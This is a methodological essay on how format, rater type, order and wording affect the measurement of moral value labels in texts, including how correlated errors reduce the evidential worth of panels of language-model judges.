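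The evidence is weaker than it looks from those percentages. Rankings are ipsative, meaning a person who moves obedience up must move something else down, so some opposition between the qualities was certain to appear. The researchers used a version of factor analysis that allows for this, but it fit poorly, scoring .66 on an index where 1 is perfect. The .966 correlation is across the 13 qualities, not across people. Each parent used only one method, so the survey could not show whether parents who ranked self-direction high would also have rated it high.

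In 1988, *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis* examined 466 adults from the same survey. Leaving out people who had rated nearly all the qualities the same made the results from ratings resemble those from rankings. The paper concludes that these people had avoided a difficult choice and that ranking may be the better method. But leaving them out would also remove anyone who sincerely valued all the qualities alike, and the comparison cannot distinguish those people from the ones who avoided choosing.

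In *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) had the same participants rank and rate 42 values, give their attitudes on 30 controversial issues and judge the acceptability of 74 kinds of behaviour. The researchers chose 18 pairs of a value and a related attitude in advance, and also correlated honesty with judgments of 18 dishonest acts. Across these 36 relationships, ratings predicted attitudes and judgments better than rankings did overall. Ratings also tended to do better among the two-thirds of participants whose ratings differed least between values. If laziness had caused those similar ratings, ranking should have helped these participants most.

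That result seriously weakens the argument for ranking. A person who must put 42 values in order has to break many ties arbitrarily, which adds noise. Part of the advantage of ratings could still be method variance, because attitude questions are usually answered on rating scales too, and someone who favours high numbers will favour them on both sets of scales. A fairer test would use an outside measure with a different format, such as observed behaviour.

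The two sides were partly measuring different things. One side found that social background predicted which of two opposed values parents put first, which concerns priorities. Maio and colleagues asked whether people who care more about honesty judge dishonesty more harshly, which concerns the strength of one value. Value labels usually describe how strong a value is in a text, so Maio and colleagues' 1996 result is more relevant to them. It also means that an annotator who gives care and fairness equal marks may be right.

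Different formats can agree, at least when people describe themselves. Oishi et al. (1998), in *The Measurement of Values and Individualism-Collectivism*, compared the Schwartz Value Survey, in which people rate values as guiding principles, with a survey of pairwise comparisons and another based on personal goals. The three measures converged and correlated similarly with a scale of individualism and collectivism. Schwartz, Melech and colleagues (2001), in *Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values*, gave 200 Israeli students the Schwartz Value Survey and the less abstract Portrait Values Questionnaire, and reported convergent and discriminant validity for the ten values. They used their larger samples, 3,210 people in South Africa and 5,867 in Italy, to test whether the portraits reproduce the circle of values, not whether two methods agree.

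In both studies, each participant answered different kinds of questions about their own values. People know their own priorities before they open a questionnaire, whereas an annotator forms an opinion of a text while answering. The convergence is encouraging for value labels, but it could be weaker for annotators.

### Vignette judgments

In a vignette format, people read a short account of someone's conduct and judge how wrong it was, or which of two acts was worse. Their answers depend on their own values, so vignettes suit studies of people or language models. This is a problem when the aim is to label texts, because asking how wrong a nurse was to admit a boy after visiting hours would measure the annotator's opinion of the nurse. The team could instead ask annotators whether the text's author would condemn the conduct in several standard vignettes, some about harm and others about disobedience.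 A text's care score would be the average predicted condemnation over the harm vignettes.

Clifford and colleagues developed such a standard set for moral foundations theory in 2015. They wrote brief scenes that could happen in everyday life, each showing a violation of one foundation, and kept them similar in length and free of overt politics. They tested 132 vignettes on 416 Americans aged 18 to 40. Respondents linked the vignettes to the intended foundations, and their ratings of wrongness correlated broadly with their answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The questionnaire's 30 items are more abstract. For one item, people rate how relevant "whether or not someone was harmed" is to their moral judgments.

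Vignettes and abstract items can lead to quite different conclusions. Studies based on the questionnaire had found that liberals give weight mainly to care and fairness, while conservatives give weight to all five foundations. In February 2022 the polling company YouGov showed 74 of Clifford's vignettes, lightly edited, to 1,598 people in the United Kingdom and 2,375 in the United States. Each person saw six random pairs and chose the act that was more wrong, or said that both were about equally wrong. In one pair, a man lied about how many days he had taken off work, and another punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain. In April 2023 YouGov asked another 2,321 Americans to compare pairs of items from the questionnaire.

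A version of the Bradley-Terry model turned both sets of choices into scores for each political group. The table shows how closely the groups' scores correlated across vignettes or items in the United States.

| Groups compared | Concrete vignettes | Abstract questionnaire items |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | .91 | .37 |
| Strongly liberal and strongly conservative | .82 | .05 |

In the United Kingdom, the correlation between left and right for the vignettes was .94. The questionnaire has so few items that its figures are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the correlation of .37 runs from −.02 to .68. Even so, people who disagree about which principles matter seem to agree about which acts are worse. Both surveys used pairwise comparison, so the difference cannot be due to one using ratings and the other choices. It comes from either the material or the questions that went with it. People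 chose the vignette that was "more wrong", but the questionnaire item they agreed with more or found more relevant.

The gap between .91 and .37 probably exaggerates how much more the groups agreed on the vignettes. The vignettes varied far more in severity than the questionnaire items varied in importance, and a wide range raises correlations. Suppose each group's scores consist of a common ranking plus its own deviations with a variance of 1. If the common ranking has a variance of 10, the groups correlate at 10/11, or .91. If it has a variance of .6, they correlate at .6/1.6, or about .38, although they disagree by the same amount. Range cannot explain the whole gap, because the weight people gave to care, fairness, authority and sanctity also varied less with their politics on the vignettes. Only loyalty showed about the same slope in both surveys.

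Results for sanctity, the foundation that Trager and colleagues call purity, differed even between studies that used vignettes from the same set. When Clifford and colleagues had people rate the vignettes one at a time, judgments of sanctity violations were strongly related to political ideology. YouGov's paired comparisons showed no such relation. The rating study used a small, unrepresentative sample of younger adults and the comparisons used national samples, so either the format or the sample could explain the difference. Using both formats in both samples would have separated these explanations.

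Vignettes also bring in method variance through their details. In the American data, the foundation a vignette violated explained only 31% of the variation in its severity, and the rest belonged to the particular scene. A researcher who used one vignette per foundation would mostly be comparing scenes. If foundation and scene account for 31% and 69% of the variance, the foundation's share in an average over $n$ vignettes is

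$$\frac{.31}{.31 + .69/n}$$

which is 69% for five vignettes and 82% for ten. Averaging does not help if every vignette for one value is more severe than those for another. In Wasson and colleagues' test, human raters had judged the violations of physical care more severe than those of loyalty in all six sets. The models' tendency to put physical care first may therefore reflect the severity of the scenes and not a priority among principles.

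### Free text

Free-text answers need one person or machine to write them and another to score them, while the other formats need only one. In the invented study, two coders each code all five descriptions of a text, and the text's care score is the share of the ten codes that mark care.

Suppose both coders mark care in the same three of the five descriptions. The coders agree perfectly, but the crowdworkers who wrote them are split. If 60% of all crowdworkers would have mentioned care, a score from five descriptions has a standard error of about .22, which only more descriptions, not more coders, will reduce. A high kappa between coders therefore shows that they read the descriptions alike, but it is weak evidence of how reliably the descriptions represent the text.

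The writer and the coder also add different kinds of method variance. Coders may react to particular words. Crowdworkers who write at length mention more values, which makes the values correlate positively. Those who write a single sentence tend to name only the most obvious value, which makes the values correlate negatively. If every description mentions exactly one value, the scores sum to 1 and are ipsative, even though nobody was asked to rank anything. The team should therefore limit the length of the answers but ask for every reason the crowdworker can see.

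Software can replace the human coder, usually by counting words from a dictionary. Chen and Ye (2025) built a Chinese dictionary for Schwartz's values in *From Affect to Values*. GPT-4 and a human translator translated a list of 1,068 English words, ten raters judged how well each translation fitted its value, and the researchers kept 1,033 Chinese words. Adding synonyms brought the total to 8,906. In a validation study, 230 people wrote one passage about their guiding principles and another about activities they wanted to pursue, and completed a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

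| Broad value | Text score with self-report of the same value |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | .17 |
| Conservation | −.01 |
| Self-transcendence | .19 |
| Self-enhancement | .15 |

These correlations are low, though Chen and Ye note that English versions of the dictionary had similar ones, from −.07 to .33. Different values correlated much more strongly within the text scores. Conservation and self-transcendence correlated at .68 in the texts but only .28 in the questionnaire. The text score for conservation even correlated better with self-reported self-transcendence, at .22, than with self-reported conservation. The researchers point to expressions such as filial piety, which combine concern for others with respect for tradition. The dictionary may have added to the overlap, since nearly nine-tenths of its words are synonyms added after the raters had finished.

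A habit of choosing high numbers, which can distort ratings, hardly affected the text scores. For the four broad values, these scores correlated at only .02 to .11 with people's average rating across all the questionnaire items. But writing had its own effect. People who used more positive words also used more words about achievement and power, with a correlation of .24. In self-reports, positive feelings and the same values correlated at −.15, so a researcher would draw opposite conclusions from the two methods.

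The low agreement could come from the writers, who may write about whatever is on their minds and leave out values they take for granted. It could also come from the dictionary, which misses values expressed in words it doesn't include. Having trained coders score the same 230 pairs of passages would help separate these explanations. If the coders' scores matched the self-reports well, the dictionary would be the main problem. If they matched no better than the dictionary's scores, the problem would more likely be what people wrote. The same distinction between the text and the scoring method applies when a language model writes the answers, for instance about a moral dilemma.

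Scoring choices can unintentionally make a text measure ipsative. Chen and Ye divided the number of words for each value by all the words a person wrote, so a person could score high on every value. Dividing by the number of value words instead would make the scores ipsative, because each would be a share of the same total and the shares would always sum to 1. Chen and Ye also reversed the count in sentences with an odd number of negation words, so that "I don't think integrity is important" lowers the score for conformity. This suits a measure of what the writer values, but a team that wants to know which values a text mentions would leave those counts positive.

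### Scores for the invented study

After making these choices, the team can calculate a text's care score in each format. The table shows the calculation for one invented text, which was compared with texts of average strength.

| Format | Labels for care | Score | Mean and standard deviation over 200 texts | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 4, 5, 3, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 2.8, 0.9 | 1.3 |
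| Pairwise comparison | Chosen in 8 of 10 pairs | 0.9 | 0, 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Coded free text | Marked in 7 of 10 codes | .70 | .35, .29 | 1.2 |

For simplicity, the ratings are already corrected for each rater's leniency. The standardised score is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. This text scores well above average for care in all three formats, but each score is relative to the other 199 texts, so the scores don't show whether the amount of care was the same in each format. The team never subtracts a text's average across care, fairness and authority, so a text that expresses a lot of all three can still score high on all three in any format.

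Differences in how scores are distributed can still lower correlations. Suppose one coder marks authority in 10% of texts and another marks it in 50%, including every text the first coder marked. They could rank the texts the same way and differ only in how much authority a text needs before they mark it, but their yes/no labels would correlate at just .33. The problem is smaller for averages over several raters or answers than for single yes/no labels, but free-text scores for a rare value will still cluster at zero while Bradley-Terry scores spread out on both sides of the mean. The team therefore also calculates rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the texts.

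Unequal noise causes a similar problem. If two formats measure value and method parts that correlate at $\rho$, and their reliabilities are $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$, the correlation the team should expect to observe is

$$r = \rho\sqrt{r_{11}\,r_{22}}$$

With $\rho$ at .80 and reliabilities of .80 and .60, the expected correlation is .55. A team that overlooked reliability might conclude that the noisier format measures a different value. To estimate reliability, the team randomly splits the crowdworkers in each format into two halves, scores the texts separately from each half, correlates the two sets of scores and adjusts for the smaller number of raters. For free text, it must split the people who wrote the descriptions. Splitting the two coders would give both halves the same descriptions and make the format look more reliable than it is.

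## Choosing rater types

To estimate reliability, the hypothetical team split the crowdworkers in each format into two random halves. This makes sense only if crowdworkers are interchangeable. A crowdworker can't replace the person who wrote the text or an expert who knows the theory behind the values. Either may see something different in the text, and hiring more crowdworkers won't reveal what it is.

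### When a rater counts as a method

Eid, Nussbeck and colleagues (2008), in *Structural equation modeling of multitrait-multimethod data*, distinguish interchangeable methods from structurally different ones. Koch, Schultze and colleagues (2014), in *A longitudinal multilevel CFA-MTMM model for interchangeable and structurally different methods*, explain the difference by how researchers select the raters. Interchangeable raters, such as several students who rate the same teacher, are drawn at random from a set of similar people. A pupil, a parent and a class teacher who all rate the pupil's empathy are structurally different raters, because they come from different sets and a random draw could not replace one with another.

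Crowdworkers from one pool are interchangeable in this sense, whereas an author, an ordinary reader, an expert and a language model are structurally different. *A CTC(M−1) Model for Different Types of Raters* describes a statistical model that separates the bias of an individual rater from the bias that a whole type of rater shares. Leaving format aside, the same division applies to a value label:

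$$\text{score} = \text{value part} + \text{rater-type part} + \text{individual part and error}$$

Suppose these parts have variances of .45, .15 and .40. Two panels of five crowdworkers share the first two parts, and averaging reduces the third to .08, so the panels correlate at .60/.68, or .88. Panels of 50 would correlate at .99. If one panel consists of experts instead, and their rater-type part is equally large but unrelated to the crowdworkers', panels of five correlate at .66 and panels of 50 at .74. The correlation cannot exceed .75, however many raters are added.

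Rater type therefore counts as a method. A single rater also counts as one when no other rater does the same job, as in a study with one expert or one language model.

| Raters compared | What agreement on a value would show |
|---|---|
| Two crowdworkers from one pool | The label depends little on who happened to do the task |
| Crowdworkers and the author | Readers find the value that the author meant to express |
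| Crowdworkers and trained experts | Ordinary readers find what the theory defines as the value |
| People and a language model | The model gives similar labels to people on texts of this kind |

Authors are the hardest of these raters to use. Each invented text has only one, so the team cannot average over several authors or split them into halves. It also cannot tell whether a high care score reflects the text or an author who tends to give high scores. Subtracting each author's average over the three values would not help, because it would make the scores ipsative. The team could instead have all the authors rate a few shared texts to estimate how lenient each author is.

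*The Moralization Corpus* shows how much rater types can differ on the same question. Two student assistants, three researchers with at least a year on the project and five language models used the same detailed instructions to judge whether each of 150 passages was moralizing. The students labeled 23–24% of the passages as moralizing, the researchers 38% on average and the models 59%.

The models' lower threshold explains part of the disagreement, since rates this far apart limit the correlation between the models' labels and the students' to about .47. But the students agreed with the models more than the researchers did, and a difference in threshold alone would have produced the opposite, since the researchers' rate was closer to the models'. The paper suggests that models react to surface cues, while people, and especially the researchers, also catch implicit moral demands. Many models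 marked passages that merely contained words such as "duty" or "right". Because the raters judged only one quality, though, the comparison cannot distinguish a different idea of moralizing from a general tendency to say yes.

### Halo

Thorndike found a correlation of .63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality. This suggested a halo effect but did not prove it because, as Campbell and Fiske point out, a real link between the two qualities would also have produced a high correlation. Another rater can serve as the second method needed to distinguish these explanations.

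Campbell and Fiske applied this idea to Chi's large 1937 study of halo, treating each rater as a separate method. Two raters' scores for the same trait should correlate more strongly than one rater's scores for different traits. Judging from Chi's published averages, they generally did not. The ratings had some validity only in a weaker sense, to the extent that different raters' scores correlated more strongly for the same trait than for different traits.

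Kelley and Krey published classmates' ratings of schoolchildren in 1934 that show how strong the effect can be. Ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school correlated with one another at .63 to .78. The reliabilities of the ratings were only .74 to .89, so a child's honesty score predicted the classmates' view of the child's courtesy almost as well as a second courtesy rating would have.

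Campbell also compared officers' ratings of their own leadership with ratings by their subordinates. Of the 11 variables, only recognition behaviour had a correlation between self-ratings and subordinates' ratings (.29) that was higher than all the correlations between different variables across the two kinds of rater. None of the 11 same-variable correlations exceeded those between different variables rated by the same kind of rater. Halo is one explanation, but officers and subordinates are also structurally different raters. An officer knows what he intended, and his subordinates know how he treated them, so both may be accurate in some of the ratings on which they disagree.

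Value labels can contain two kinds of halo. One comes from a single crowdworker, who may like the nurse in the invented text because of a relative in the same job, and the other from all readers alike. Both raise the correlations between values when one panel rates a text for all of them. Suppose that care and authority are unrelated and that the ratings have these variances:

| Part of a rating | One rater | Average of five |
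|---|---|---|
| Value | .50 | .50 |
| Halo that all readers share | .10 | .10 |
| Halo particular to one reader | .25 | .05 |
| Noise | .75 | .15 |

When the same panel rates both values, care and authority correlate at .15/.80, or .19. With separate panels, the correlation falls to .10/.80, or about .13, because no single rater's liking for the nurse can affect both scores. The team can try separate panels on some of the texts to see how much the correlation falls. The remaining .13 could be shared halo or a real overlap between the values.

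### Language models as raters

Ten language models can label 200 texts quickly and cheaply, and their agreement looks like strong evidence. How strong it is depends on whether they make the same errors. Suppose $n$ raters have errors of equal variance that correlate at $\rho$. The fraction $\rho$ of the error variance is common to all of them, so averaging leaves $\rho + (1-\rho)/n$ of it, whereas independent raters would leave $1/n$. The number of independent raters that would do as well is

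$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/n} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

However many raters the team adds, this number stays below $1/\rho$.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted any departure from the majority label as an error. The models' errors correlated at .39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent raters. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent raters with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

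Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models that choose the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten "judges", made by giving each of five small open-weight models two kinds of prompt. They also tested three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations for panels in which one model votes repeatedly. The last column of the table applies the formula to ten raters in every case.

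| Panel | Average error correlation | Value of ten such raters |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | .21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | .39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | .56 | 1.7 |
| *When the Judge Changes*: one MiniMax model, repeated | .66–.71 | 1.4 |
| *When the Judge Changes*: one Qwen3 model, repeated | .94–.97 | 1.0–1.1 |

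Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In Kohli's main test, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar, at .60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

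A majority vote among models does not correct errors that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Mixing strong and weak models produces more independent errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of raters rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just the three leading models from different companies. The effective number counts random noise as independence, so ten people who chose labels by tossing coins would have an effective number of ten. A team should also check a panel's accuracy or validity.

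Human raters probably share fewer errors than models do, though the comparisons are rough. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters. Kohli sampled labels from pooled answers rather than following ten actual people, and used the majority labels from the same pool to define errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of .77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. Its range for human forecasters, .1 to .3, comes from other research.

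None of these studies used value labels, for which an "error" is harder to define. Kim and colleagues came closer in another test, in which 20 models rated how well applicants' CVs suited various jobs. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, and the differences correlated at roughly .65 between typical models from different companies. Some of that correlation may come from subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings. If all three ratings were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the differences would still correlate at .50. The invented team can reduce this problem by comparing each model with a different random panel of crowdworkers.

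Evidence on moral labels is thinner and more mixed. The models in *The Moralization Corpus* agreed with one another about as much as people did. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) describes conflicting results for moral foundations. One earlier comparison found that models did better than people, while another found that models missed more moral content than expected when researchers combined the human labels inclusively.

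Models can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026) collected verdicts and explanations from people and models on 500 moral scenarios. The models' verdicts often matched the human majority, but their explanations gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect, justice and keeping promises. A study that recorded only the verdicts would have missed a difference in what value labels are supposed to capture.

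The invented team should therefore treat language models as one rater type and average their labels into one score per value and format. Agreement between two models counts as evidence of reliability. If ten models label 200 texts, the team still has 200 cases, not 2,000. Hossain and colleagues compared answers in sets of 100 pairs. In one group of sets, the difference was statistically significant in 79% of sets when every vote was treated as independent, but in only 52% when each pair was treated as one case.

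### Bias or a different moral view

Researchers disagree about what to do when rater types differ, and some treat the difference as bias to remove. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 American adults to rate typical members of eight social groups and then mark hate speech in 56 posts that mentioned those groups. For each extra point of competence that participants gave a group on an eight-point scale, they marked about 3% more posts about that group as hateful. The definition of hate speech they had read concerned attacks on a group's dignity and did not mention competence, so the stereotype should not have affected their labels.

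The effect was small, about 23% more hate labels from one end of the scale to the other. The researchers had also chosen posts that earlier expert annotators disagreed on, and stereotypes may matter less when a post is clear.

Other researchers treat disagreement as information. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, linked 170 people's judgments of hate speech to their age and personality. They argue that majority voting discards valuable minority labels. Their survey used only one hateful post and one neutral post, so it cannot show that the same differences appear across many texts. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, study moral foundations and human values, and treat disagreement as part of any subjective labeling task. If that is right, a majority label for authority may record only what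 the largest group of annotators thinks.

The pattern across values suggests which explanation is more likely. *Learning Moral Diversity* estimated each annotator's tendencies separately for each moral foundation, and found that annotators who were similar on one foundation, such as care, could be opposites on another, such as fairness. A general reluctance to mark anything as moral would affect both foundations, so a difference confined to fairness looks more like a different understanding of fairness, though this example comes from only a few annotators.

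Campbell and Fiske allowed for both views when they remarked that one tester's "unwanted response set" may be another tester's trait. Building on that remark in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should analyse traits and methods in the same way, because differences between raters or occasions can be as meaningful as differences between traits. They propose statistical tests for doing this. Researchers may still treat the method as a nuisance if that suits their aims.

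Their example, which covers five measures of motivation and achievement in five school subjects, is easier to interpret than a study of raters. Nobody thinks a student's interest in physics is a distorted measure of interest in mathematics, whereas a rater can misread a text. Analysing both sides alike sensibly avoids assuming the answer, but it does not show whether a particular group of raters has a different moral view or has made a mistake.

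How to interpret a difference between rater types depends partly on what the label is meant to measure. Suppose older crowdworkers find more authority than younger ones in certain invented texts. This difference limits any claim that the label shows what readers in general find, but it is the result itself if the study is about how generations read moral language.

The team can also check for bias. If the age difference appears in ratings but not in comparisons or free text, it probably comes from how people use the scale. If it appears in all three formats, the team can change a detail that the definition makes irrelevant, such as the nurse's nationality, and see whether one group's scores change, which would suggest a stereotype. Either way, the team should calculate each group's scores separately before averaging across groups, since a text that one group scores 5 and another scores 1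 has the same average as a text that both score 3.

### Varying rater type and format separately

Expert time is expensive, so a team might give the pairwise comparisons to experts and leave the rating scale to crowdworkers. Agreement between the two sets of care scores would be strong evidence, but if they disagreed, the team couldn't tell whether the raters or the format caused the difference.

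Kelley and Krey's study used both classmates' ratings and a word-association test that the children took themselves. For the four traits, the correlations between the ratings and the test were only .10 to .16. Because the rater and the format both differed, these correlations show that the methods failed to converge but not why.

The solution is to have both rater types use both formats. The table gives invented correlations between crowdworkers' ratings of care and three other measures of care.

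| Compared with crowdworkers' ratings | Shared besides care | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' comparisons | Rater type | .60 |
| Experts' ratings | Format | .55 |
| Experts' comparisons | Neither | .45 |

Sharing a rater type adds .15 to the correlation, and sharing a format adds .10. A team that had collected only crowdworkers' ratings and experts' comparisons would have only the .45 correlation and could not separate the effect of rater type from the effect of format. Subtracting the correlations assumes that the measures have similar reliabilities and that the rater effect is the same size in both formats. Correlating the experts' ratings with their comparisons tests the second assumption, and the result should also be about .60.

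Hossain and colleagues could make a similar check because each of their five small models used both kinds of prompt. In their main data, sharing a kind of prompt made no difference to how strongly two judges' errors correlated, while sharing a model lowered the correlation by .08. In a second data set, sharing a model raised it by .19. The effect of a rater type can therefore depend on the material, so a team should not assume that an estimate from one set of texts applies to another.

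The main invented study uses only crowdworkers, so the team also has experts label 100 randomly chosen texts to examine rater type. Three experts rate the texts and three others compare them, just as separate groups of crowdworkers do. This takes 900 ratings and 1,500 choices, with each text appearing in ten comparisons per value. The experts use the same definitions and instructions as the crowdworkers, because giving them a longer manual would mix the effect of the manual with the effect of rater type.

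With 100 texts, a correlation of .55 has a 95% interval of about .40 to .67, and one of .45 has an interval of about .28 to .59. A gap of .10 for care alone could easily be due to chance, so the team checks whether fairness and authority show similar gaps. Language models are cheap enough to label all 200 texts in all three formats. In the free-text format, the models write the descriptions and the human coders mark the values, because a model that did both could repeat the same misreading in each.

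## How a shared order or wording produces agreement

When annotators of any type answer the same question about texts in the same order, both the question and the order can increase their agreement. The question can push everyone toward one answer on every text, which raises raw agreement but not kappa. The order can shift answers to particular texts in the same way for everyone, which also raises kappa and correlations.

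### A push toward one answer

Suppose two annotators judge whether the conduct in each invented text was wrong, and the question is so loaded that each answers "wrong" 90% of the time regardless of the text. Both answer "wrong" on .9 × .9, or 81%, of the texts, and both answer "not wrong" on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Chance predicts the same 82% at those rates:

$$\kappa = \frac{.82 - .82}{1 - .82} = 0$$

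With a neutral question, two equally inattentive annotators might split their answers evenly and agree on 50% of the texts. The loaded wording raises their agreement by 32 percentage points without making the labels more informative.

Real annotators read the texts, so suppose that their impressions of how wrong the conduct was follow a normal distribution and correlate at .60. Each annotator answers "wrong" when the impression passes a threshold, and a loaded question lowers that threshold.

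| Invented wording | "Wrong" answers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 70% | .41 |
| Loaded | 90% | 88% | .32 |

Raw agreement is 18 points higher under the loaded wording, although the annotators understand the texts no better. Kappa falls because, with the lower threshold, their labels no longer show most of the differences between texts that both annotators had noticed. On a rating scale, wording that shifts every score by the same amount doesn't change correlations unless scores start to bunch up at the end of the scale.

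### A shift in particular texts

Suppose the text about the nurse always follows one about a torturer. Her offence may look trivial by contrast, or annotators who have just given a harsh verdict may give another to be consistent. Either way, the preceding text changes her text's score, and if all annotators see the texts in the same order, their scores for it move in the same direction.

Let the value account for .4 of the variance in one annotator's scores, the shift from order for .2 and individual noise for .4. In a fixed order, two annotators share the value and the shift, so their scores correlate at

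$$r_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{.4 + .2}{.4 + .2 + .4} = .6$$

If each annotator gets a separate random order, the shifts still occur but no longer coincide, so they behave like noise and the correlation drops to .4. The team with the fixed order would report higher agreement even though its annotators don't judge the value any more accurately.

Averaging makes the contrast sharper. The table compares panels of five annotators.

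| Invented order of texts | Correlation between two panels | Correlation of a panel's average with the value itself |
|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | .88 | .77 |
| Random for each annotator | .77 | .88 |

The fixed order gives the more reliable scores and the less valid ones.

A fixed order can also raise the correlation between two different values. If a grave neighbouring text changes a text's care and authority scores in the same way, and the values are otherwise unrelated, the panel averages in a fixed order correlate at .2/.68, or .29, which looks just like halo. If the team uses the same order for both its rating scale and its free-text task, the shift also raises the correlations on the validity diagonal, which looks like convergence between unlike methods.

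Wording can have the same effect. A question that contains the word "obey" might raise authority scores only for texts with soldiers or teachers in them. The effect on kappa depends on whether the shift in scores varies from text to text, not on whether order or wording causes it.

### Order effects in moral judgment

The best evidence that order changes moral judgments comes from dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented such cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and found order effects of similar size in all three.

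In a follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated two cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Everyone rated Switch, in which someone diverts a boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. The other case was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

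| Case | Average when seen first | Average when seen second | Effect size *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | .62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | .31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | .18 |

Participants rated Switch, the mildest case, more harshly after a more serious one, so consistency seems to have affected their ratings more than contrast did. 24% of participants gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Switch came second.

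Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each case and were told to consider other versions of it and other ways of describing it. Neither the delay nor a degree in philosophy reduced the order effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems showed effects at least as large as other philosophers did. The main comparisons between philosophers and other participants had a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference, but comparisons among subgroups of philosophers had less power. These results give a team little reason to expect trained experts to be immune to order effects.

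Order can raise kappa and correlations only if its effects differ between cases, as these do. But these effects are smaller than the shift in the invented example. If order moved half of the invented texts by .62 of the standard deviation of individual noise, the shift would have a variance of about .04, not .20. A fixed order would then raise the correlation between two annotators from about .48 to .52. For the variance to reach .20, order would have to move half the texts by 1.4 standard deviations. A fixed order therefore probably inflates agreement modestly, unless annotated texts are much more sensitive to their neighbours than Switch was.

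### Wording effects in moral judgment

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by wording that leaves the facts the same. Most research on it builds on a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. In it, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain programme was preferred by 72% of people when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but by only 22% when the same outcomes were described as deaths.

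Schwitzgebel and Cushman included close variants of this problem in their study. Among philosophers who saw one of these variants first, 79% chose the risky option when the wording mentioned deaths and 32% when it mentioned lives saved. Two philosophers picked at random would therefore agree 67% of the time if both had read about deaths, 56% if both had read about lives saved, and 40% if they had read different versions.

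At those rates, wording alone can also produce a positive kappa. If every philosopher judged two equivalent scenarios, one always worded as deaths and the other always as lives saved, and chose at the rates just given, kappa across the two would be about .22. The philosophers would seem to agree on which scenario calls for a gamble, although the scenarios differ only in wording.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared positive and negative descriptions of the same moral options. When different people saw the two wordings, the average effect was *d* = .50 (95% interval .44 to .57). When the same people saw both, it was .67. The two figures use different standard deviations, so the larger one does not mean that the effect is stronger within a person.

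The published average of .50 is almost certainly too high. Small studies with weak effects were missing, and many results fell near the threshold for statistical significance. A correction that added 93 hypothetical missing studies lowered the estimate to .22. That correction assumes the gap comes from unpublished studies, and the true effects also varied considerably between experiments, so neither figure safely predicts the effect for a new question. Most of the experiments used the disease problem or a variant of it. Only 25 effect sizes came from scenarios without lives at risk, and these averaged .43. Still, the effect itself is not in serious doubt. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, contrasts framing research with priming research, where many well-known findings have failed to replicate.

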